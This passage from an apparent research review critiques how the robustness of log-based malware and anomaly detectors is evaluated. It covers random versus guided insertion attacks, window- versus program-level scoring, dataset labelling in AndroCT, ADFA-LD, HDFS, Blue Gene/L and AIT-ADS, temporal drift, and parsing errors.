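Random insertions are a poor test of how well a detector withstands insertions chosen by an attacker. In the 2019 comparison by Rosenberg and colleagues, the undefended LSTM caught most sequences with random insertions but none of those altered by the guided attacks. Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, found that feedback-guided insertion succeeded in about 60 to 62 per cent of attempts against adversarial training, sequence squeezing and Defense Sequence-GAN on AndroCT. In an earlier test by Zhan and colleagues, random insertion at a rate of 40 per cent evaded the same three defences in only 23 to 28 per cent of sequences, although the underlying classifiers may have differed. Tan and colleagues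 did not test the critical-units defence, so it is unknown how much worse it would do against guided insertion.

The experiment also does not test an adaptive attacker, who would have both the list of critical units and the model's classifications. This omission could matter a great deal, because no defence in the 2019 comparison caught more than 39 per cent of the sequences from adaptive attacks.

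Published figures sometimes show that an attack was not properly adapted. The nearest-neighbour defence caught 88.8 per cent of sequences from the white-box attack but only 40.6 per cent of those with random insertions. An attacker who knows everything about the model can still insert events at random, so recall against that attacker cannot be higher than 40.6 per cent. By the same reasoning, the figure for sequence squeezing drops from 87.0 to 48.6 per cent, its result against the black-box attack. Counting a sequence as missed if any of the attacks succeeds on it would be better than taking the lowest recall against a single attack, because two attacks that each evade the detector on 30 per cent of sequences could together evade it on anything from 30 to 60 per cent.

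A larger attack budget should never help the defender, because an attacker who may insert 25 per cent can choose to insert only 20. Yet the critical-unit model's recall rose from 0.935 at 20 per cent to 0.954 at 25 per cent. The curve therefore does not show the best attack within each budget, and part of its shape comes from chance or from changes to the model.

The published attack leaves benign sequences unchanged, which is right for measuring evasion, but false alarms still rose for an unexplained reason, and this also lowered F1. If false alarms had stayed at 1 per 1,000 with recall at 0.902, F1 would have been 0.948 instead of 0.923. The higher figure is not a fair measure of the model, because a looser threshold may have caused both the extra false alarms and some of the recall. Setting the threshold on unaltered data and keeping it fixed during the attack would remove this ambiguity.

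Zhan and colleagues also did not test whether the altered sequences were feasible. If some are impossible, the model may be more robust than its score suggests. However, a malware author who exceeds the 40 per cent limit may do more damage.

### Windows and programs

The insertion experiment scored single windows, and the results look very different for whole programs. Suppose every program produces ten independent windows and one alarm is enough to flag it. The undefended LSTM's window recall was 0.607 at 40 per cent insertion, so it would miss a malicious program with probability 0.393¹⁰, or less than 1 in 10,000.

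The same rule increases false alarms. For a benign program with ten windows, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per window becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, per program, and a rate of 5 per cent becomes 40 per cent. Longer runs raise the rate further. At 1 per cent per window, a program with 100 windows has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

Requiring more than one alarm reduces this problem considerably. The table shows the effect for ten windows, first when all malicious windows are independent, then when a fifth of the malicious programs are well disguised. In the second case, the detector catches 3.5 per cent of the windows from disguised programs and 75 per cent of the other malicious windows, so average window recall is still 0.607.

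| Alarms needed to flag a program | Benign programs flagged | Malicious programs caught, independent windows | Malicious programs caught, a fifth disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 99.9% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 98.9% | 80.1% |

The second case is closer to what happens under attack. Windows from one program often contain the same repeated activity, so a change that hides one window is likely to hide others. The same model, with the same weaknesses, also checks every window. An attacker with feedback can find out which windows still raise an alarm, keep changing those, and use the program only when all ten go undetected. The misses are therefore not independent. If a program's windows are always either all detected or all missed, program recall is no higher than window recall, 60.7 per cent.

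The same caution applies to attack success rates. An attack that gets each window past the detector with probability 0.6 would evade the detector in all ten windows of a program 0.6 per cent of the time if the windows were independent, but up to 60 per cent of the time if they were not. Benign windows are not independent either, and if false alarms cluster in a few unusual programs, fewer than 9.6 per cent of benign programs will be flagged.

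Zhan and colleagues report program-level results only for their test on apps from later years, where one abnormal window was enough to flag an app. Trained on apps from 2014, the critical-unit model averaged an F1 of 0.729 on apps from 2015 to 2017, the highest of the methods compared. But malware made up more than half of the test apps in each of those years, so a detector that flagged every app would have averaged 0.713, based on the published sample counts. The model's small lead over that detector is weak evidence that it could separate malware from benign apps at the program level. The test apps were also newer than the training data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the low score comes from flagging apps on a single abnormal window.

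Even without an attack, the choice of unit can change a score. Ndichu and colleagues grouped alerts from simulated intrusions into sessions and varied the maximum session length between 5 and 120 minutes. F1 ranged from 80.0 to 90.9 per cent and was highest at 60 minutes.

Canale measures recall by attack, precision by alert, and analysts' workload by dossier. A dossier collects the alerts about one entity, such as an account or machine, within 24 hours. An attack that touches several systems can raise many alerts, and losing most of them doesn't lower recall as long as one still reaches an analyst. In an evaluation that counted only alerts, the same loss would appear as a serious failure.

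## Whether robustness holds across log sources

Most of the evidence that a defence can protect a model on behaviour logs comes from a single source, the 2019 Android logs in AndroCT. Other logs have different vocabularies and sequence lengths. Datasets also differ in what counts as an anomaly, which may be an attack or a failed disk write.

### What the common datasets record

| Dataset | One event is | Published | Event types | Typical sequence | A positive label means |
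|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroCT | a function call in an Android app | 2021 | not fixed | ten-minute run | at least ten antivirus tools flagged the app |
| ADFA-LD | a Linux system call | 2013 | 175 | 462 events | the trace comes from an attack |
| HDFS | a message from a storage system | 2009 | 29 to 53 | 19 events | experts judged the session abnormal |
| Blue Gene/L (BGL) | a message from a supercomputer | 2007 | 1,847 to 2,746 | 100-event window | the window contains an alert message |
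| AIT-ADS | an alert from a security tool | 2023 | 93 | depends on the session rule | the alert occurred during an attack phase |

Li, Fu and Cai (2021) built *AndroCT* by running 35,974 apps from 2010 to 2019 with random inputs, once on an emulator and once on a phone. They kept an app as malware only if at least ten of the tools on VirusTotal flagged it, and as benign only if none did. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes malware that most tools miss, which is the malware that matters most for testing robustness.

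Many windows labelled malicious probably record nothing harmful, because AndroCT labels whole apps and Zhan and colleagues classify windows. The original malicious sequence they print consists of the calls size, booleanValue, hashCode, equals and valueOf, all routine operations in Java programs. A classifier may also learn where the apps came from, because all the benign apps for 2019 came from Google Play and all the malware from AndroZoo, a research archive.

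Creech and Hu built ADFA-LD at the Australian Defence Force Academy by recording a Linux server in normal operation and under web attacks. According to *LLM meets ML* (2024), a study of detection on changing logs, the dataset's 5,951 traces each contain between 75 and 4,474 system calls. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* left ADFA-LD out because the public version replaces the names of the calls with numbers. It does cite earlier work that found anomalies in ADFA-LD harder to detect than those in HDFS or Blue Gene/L.

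The HDFS and Blue Gene/L logs contain no labelled attacks. The HDFS log covers 39 hours of data processing on more than 200 rented Amazon machines, and Hadoop specialists judged each storage block normal or anomalous, according to *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025). The Blue Gene/L log comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Reducing Events to Augment Log-based Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) reports that 348,460 of the log's 4.7 million messages, or 7.3 per cent, are anomalous. A window is anomalous if it contains at least one such message, so the proportion rises to 10.1 per cent for windows of 100 messages and about 18 per cent for the one-hour windows that Le and Zhang used.

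AIT-ADS contains attacks, but its events are alerts from other detectors. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, ran the rule-based monitor Wazuh, the network monitor Suricata and the anomaly detector AMiner over logs from eight simulated company networks. The logs from each network include a variant of the same attack, which progresses from scanning through password cracking to taking over a server. The *AIT Alert Data Set* record lists about 2.66 million alerts, ranging from 45,544 to 634,246 per network.

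Landauer and colleagues assigned the labels by time, so a false alarm during an attack phase could count as part of the attack. The logs also begin after the theft of files through disguised DNS requests (look-ups of internet addresses) has started. A next-event detector that treats the opening period as normal would therefore learn the theft as normal behaviour.

The tools also differ greatly in the share of their alerts that relate to an attack. In the AIT-ADS alerts that *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) used, that share was a third for Wazuh but no more than about 1 per cent for Suricata.

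### How the log changes a defence

The same defence settings can have very different effects on different logs. The table shows several measures from earlier sections applied to typical sequences from three datasets, with vocabularies of 29 types for HDFS and 2,746 for Blue Gene/L.

| | HDFS | Blue Gene/L | ADFA-LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events inserted at a 40% injection rate | 8 | 40 | 185 |
| Different sequences after one insertion | 561 | 277,246 | 80,563 |
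| Share of event types that a top-9 rule accepts | 31% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Events left in a copy after 90% random deletion | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| Chance of containing a given three-event unit, gaps allowed | 3% | under 0.001% | 49% |

A small vocabulary lets a defender test every possible insertion, but it also makes a top-9 rule very permissive. A large vocabulary makes the rule stricter, but more harmless event types will be missing from the training data and cause false alarms.

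Random deletion works better on longer sequences because each thinned copy keeps more evidence. If 90 per cent of events are deleted, a guarantee against six insertions, based on the bound for inserted events, would cover an injection rate of about 31 per cent in a typical HDFS session and 1.3 per cent in an ADFA-LD trace. The HDFS figure is mostly theoretical, however, because a classifier would have to recognise the session from the two or so events left after deletion.

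Long sequences are a problem for the critical-unit method because it allows gaps of any length between a unit's events. The last row gives only a rough estimate of the risk, since it assumes that events are independent and equally common. At a 40 per cent injection rate, the estimate for an ADFA-LD trace rises from 49 to 71 per cent. Zhan and colleagues cut their logs into shorter windows, which should reduce the problem, but they give neither the window length nor the size of the Android vocabulary.

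Log sources also differ in how much a single event reveals. A system call, such as a read, shows little about the program's purpose on its own, so a detector needs the surrounding calls. In Blue Gene/L, the wording of one message often reveals the fault. In AIT-ADS, an attack step that triggers none of the three tools leaves no event, so even a robust model cannot detect that step from the alerts.

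### The critical-unit model on Linux system calls

Zhan and colleagues repeated their random-insertion attack on ADFA-LD to test whether the critical-unit model also works on system calls. They compared the model with sequence squeezing, Defense Sequence-GAN, adversarial training and GuardOL, and report that it had the highest F1 at every injection rate. They also report that its F1 fell by 5.68 per cent on AndroCT and 10.38 per cent on ADFA-LD as the insertion rate rose from 5 to 40 per cent.

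The AndroCT figure does not match the paper's table, in which F1 falls from 0.971 to 0.923 over that range, a loss of 4.8 points, or 4.9 per cent of the starting value. Measuring from the unaltered logs gives a loss of 6.0 points, or 6.1 per cent, which does not match either. The figure may come from a separate run or a calculation error.

They also state that the critical-unit model lost less than any other defence on both datasets. In their AndroCT results, however, GuardOL lost only 2.2 points over the same range, although its score was always below the critical-unit model's.

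The paper presents the ADFA-LD results only as F1 curves, so readers cannot check the 10.38 per cent against a table or separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the figure is roughly right, the model lost about twice as much on system calls as on Android calls. The ranking of the defences therefore seems to carry over better than the size of the loss. Chance matches in a small vocabulary or the limited meaning of individual system calls could explain the larger loss, but the experiment tested neither.

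Zhan and colleagues used the same insertion procedure on both datasets, so the ADFA-LD result extends the evidence to another log source but not to attackers who use guided insertions, substitutions or reordering.

### Android apps from later years

Zhan and colleagues also trained the critical-unit model on apps from 2013 or 2014 and tested it on apps from later years, up to 2017.

They compared it with three detectors for Android. DroidSpan profiles how an app accesses sensitive data, such as account details. DroidEvolver combines the votes of several models, and MamaDroid models the transitions between groups of API calls. The table gives mean F1 scores. Its last row is the score for flagging every app, calculated from the published sample counts.

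| Method | Trained on 2013, tested on 2014–2017 | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-unit model | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| DroidSpan | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.604 | 0.615 |
| MamaDroid | 0.579 | 0.614 |
| Flagging every app | 0.653 | 0.713 |

DroidEvolver and MamaDroid scored below the rule that flags everything, so beating them means little. The critical-unit model led DroidSpan by 2.8 points with the 2013 training data and by 0.6 points with the 2014 data, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

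DroidSpan did better than the critical-unit model in some years, including 2014 and 2017 when both models trained on 2013 data. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to DroidSpan's built-in information about sensitive data in Android, which the critical-unit model lacks. Because DroidSpan relies on this information, it cannot run on a log of Linux system calls. DroidSpan may also have had an advantage because its author, Haipeng Cai, helped create AndroCT, the dataset used in this comparison.

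Some of the change between years comes from how Li and colleagues collected the apps. From 2013 to 2016, the benign apps came from AndroZoo and the malware from VirusShare. In 2017, the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware from AndroZoo. A lower score in 2017 could therefore reflect the new sources rather than new behaviour. Malware also rose from 31 per cent of the test apps in 2014 to more than half in each later year, which by itself raises F1. The operating system did not contribute, because every app ran on Android 6.0.

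### Can drift over the years stand in for an attacker?

Zhan and colleagues treat later logs as perturbed data, which has some merit. Real apps all work, and they change in ways that the insertion attack leaves out, such as dropping old calls and adopting new ones. The mean F1 on the later apps was about 0.72, far below the 0.923 that the critical-unit model reached under the strongest insertion attack, although the later-year test scored whole apps instead of windows.

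An evasion attack changes malicious programs to get past a particular detector, while drift changes both benign and malicious programs. A detector's F1 may fall over the years mainly because it flags new benign apps, and such a fall would not measure how well it resists evasion. Malware writers from 2014 to 2017 may have been trying to evade other detectors, but they had no access to a model that appeared in 2023, so they could not have searched for its weaknesses.

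Drift is an even weaker substitute because of how Li and colleagues selected the apps. They counted an app as malware only if at least ten VirusTotal tools detected it, which ruled out apps that evaded most of the tools. They also discarded apps if the random inputs exercised less than 60 per cent of the code, which could exclude malware that stays inactive when it recognises an emulator. The dataset therefore probably lacks many of the most evasive programs from each year.

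The later-year test is still useful for deciding how soon a detector needs retraining. A better test of evasion would pair each malicious app with an altered version that still works, then compare the same model's output on both. Running this test on apps from several years would also show whether the model becomes easier to evade as it ages.

### Semantic vectors for changing messages

Research on system logs has paid more attention to natural changes in the logs. DeepLog has a fixed set of outputs, one for each known event type, so a developer who changes one word in a message can create an event type that was absent from its training data. LogRobust, a supervised sequence classifier from 2019, was one of the first systems to address this problem directly.

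As Wijesinghe and Hemmati describe it, LogRobust extracts the constant part of each message, looks up a pre-trained vector for every word and combines the vectors, giving more weight to words that distinguish one message from others. An LSTM reads the resulting vectors in both directions and uses attention to decide which events matter most. Xiao and colleagues use a similar representation, in which the vector for a message type t is:

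e(t) = Σ IDF(w) × φ(w) / Σ IDF(w)

The sums run over the words w in the message. φ(w) is the vector for a word, and IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer message types. Suppose a message has five equally weighted words with unrelated vectors of equal length. If a developer replaces one word with another unrelated word, the similarity between the old and new message vectors is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If the new word's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the old one's, the message vectors have a similarity of 0.98. With a one-hot vector for each message type, either change would reduce the similarity to 0.

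According to *MoniLog*, a design for monitoring the French cloud provider 3DS OUTSCALE, LogRobust's developers tested the model on HDFS logs in which messages had been reworded, shuffled, duplicated or badly parsed. Anomalies made up half of LogRobust's training data, far more than most operators could collect. *MoniLog* warns that a model trained this way may learn to recognise those anomalies rather than normal operation.

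HDFS is also an unusually regular log. Wijesinghe and Hemmati studied a small commercial service whose log had 142 message types in 170,566 messages, while HDFS has 53 types in a log about 65 times as long. A defence that works on artificial changes to HDFS may work less well on software whose developers rewrite messages every week.

### Parsing errors

Parsing errors can change the event sequence even when the software stays the same. If a parser treats a variable value as part of the constant text, each new value creates a new event type. If it merges two different messages, a failure may get the same event type as a routine action.

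*MoniLog* reports that Drain was the most accurate parser in several comparisons, but criticises its dependence on two settings and on hand-written rules for recognising values such as addresses. This dependence becomes a bigger problem as the number of sources grows. One system at 3DS OUTSCALE receives logs from 24 sources, and messages can arrive twice or out of order. Almost 60 per cent of the words in its internal messages come from attached structured data, which *MoniLog* recommends removing before parsing.

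The usual measure of parser accuracy checks only whether messages of the same type end up together. *MoniLog* proposes counting how many words the parser correctly classifies as constant or variable. For a set of n messages, the score is:

(1/n) × Σ (correct words in message i / total words in message i)

This would catch a parser that groups messages correctly but loses the value that reveals the problem, such as an impossibly large transfer. *MoniLog* is a plan for future work and reports no experiments with this score.

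An attacker might also exploit parsing errors by choosing a file name or other value that makes the parser assign a message the wrong event type. This would give the attacker some control over the model's vocabulary without their having to forge any messages. A test with randomly placed parsing errors would not measure this risk.

### Scores that depend on the test procedure

Xiao and colleagues showed in 2026 that results on HDFS and Blue Gene/L depend heavily on the evaluation protocol, even without an attacker. In HDFS, 98.1 per cent of sessions share their exact event sequence with at least one other session. When the researchers split the sessions at random, 99.95 per cent of the test sessions had the same event counts as some training session, so the test mostly measured how well the models recognised familiar patterns.

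They then kept HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. For Blue Gene/L, they trained on the first 70 per cent of the log and tested on the rest. The table gives average precision for four of their six detectors. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new count patterns | Blue Gene/L, random | Blue Gene/L, later period |
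|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Event counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Word vectors, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Word vectors with XGBoost came last of these four on new HDFS patterns but first on the later part of Blue Gene/L. The Blue Gene/L result fits the purpose of semantic vectors, which is to handle unfamiliar messages, because that log kept producing new message types. The HDFS order is uncertain because scores varied so much between runs. A ranking on one log may therefore not predict the ranking on another.

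The word-vector model's average precision on Blue Gene/L ranged from 0.617 to 0.741 depending only on the parser. The test period affected some detectors even more. XGBoost with event counts scored 0.902 on one tenth of the log. Xiao and colleagues then retrained it with more data, and it scored 0.376 on the next tenth.

Transfer between systems was even worse. Word vectors and XGBoost trained on HDFS and tested on Blue Gene/L had an average precision of 0.191, compared with about 0.101 for a random ranking. The model had no vector for any of the words in 91.7 per cent of Blue Gene/L message types. Access to the unlabelled message types from Blue Gene/L raised average precision to 0.325.

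A chronological split can raise the F1 score when the test period contains a higher proportion of anomalies. On AIT-ADS, Ndichu and colleagues measured an F1 of 92.9 per cent for NLLog with mixed training and test periods, and 93.9 per cent when they tested on the newest fifth of the data. The false-positive rate also rose, from 0.14 to 0.90 per cent. Anomalies made up 37.4 per cent of the newest fifth, compared with about 16 per cent of the whole dataset. If both proportions had been the same, the chronological F1 would have been about 92.3 per cent.

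These results are a reason for caution about small differences between defences. Zhan and colleagues do not say whether windows from the same app could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, the AndroCT scores may have the same problem as scores from a random HDFS split, and the unaltered parts of a padded sequence might match training data.

### Why tolerance of natural change is not enough

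Natural changes in logs show how a detector handles typical variations, but an attacker needs only one variation that evades detection. Suppose a detector still catches 99 per cent of the natural variants of a malicious log. An attacker who could test independent variants against a copy of the detector would have a 63 per cent chance of evading it within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300. An attacker who learns from each result should need fewer attempts.

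Semantic vectors help when a familiar event appears in unfamiliar words, but they do not address benign padding. The inserted benign events are already familiar, and they may still dilute the effect of the malicious events on the classifier.

Greater tolerance of new log messages can make evasion easier. LogAnomaly replaces a new message type with the most similar known one, which prevents false alarms after minor software updates. If a malicious action produces a message much like a routine one, the same replacement could hide the action.

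A model that tolerates every change of a given kind, not only those in a test set, also tolerates such changes when an attacker makes them. For example, a model that ignores order withstands any reordering within a session, whether a slow network or an attacker caused it. LogRobust's tests on a sample of shuffled logs do not show that it tolerates every reordering, because an attacker could choose an order that the sample left out.

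Xiao and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the logs, parsers or labels, and describe their task as screening for failures and alerts. They point to CAShift, a 2025 benchmark for detecting cloud attacks as normal behaviour changes, as a complementary setting. Adding altered but working versions of CAShift's attacks would let researchers measure the effects of evasion and natural change separately, then together.
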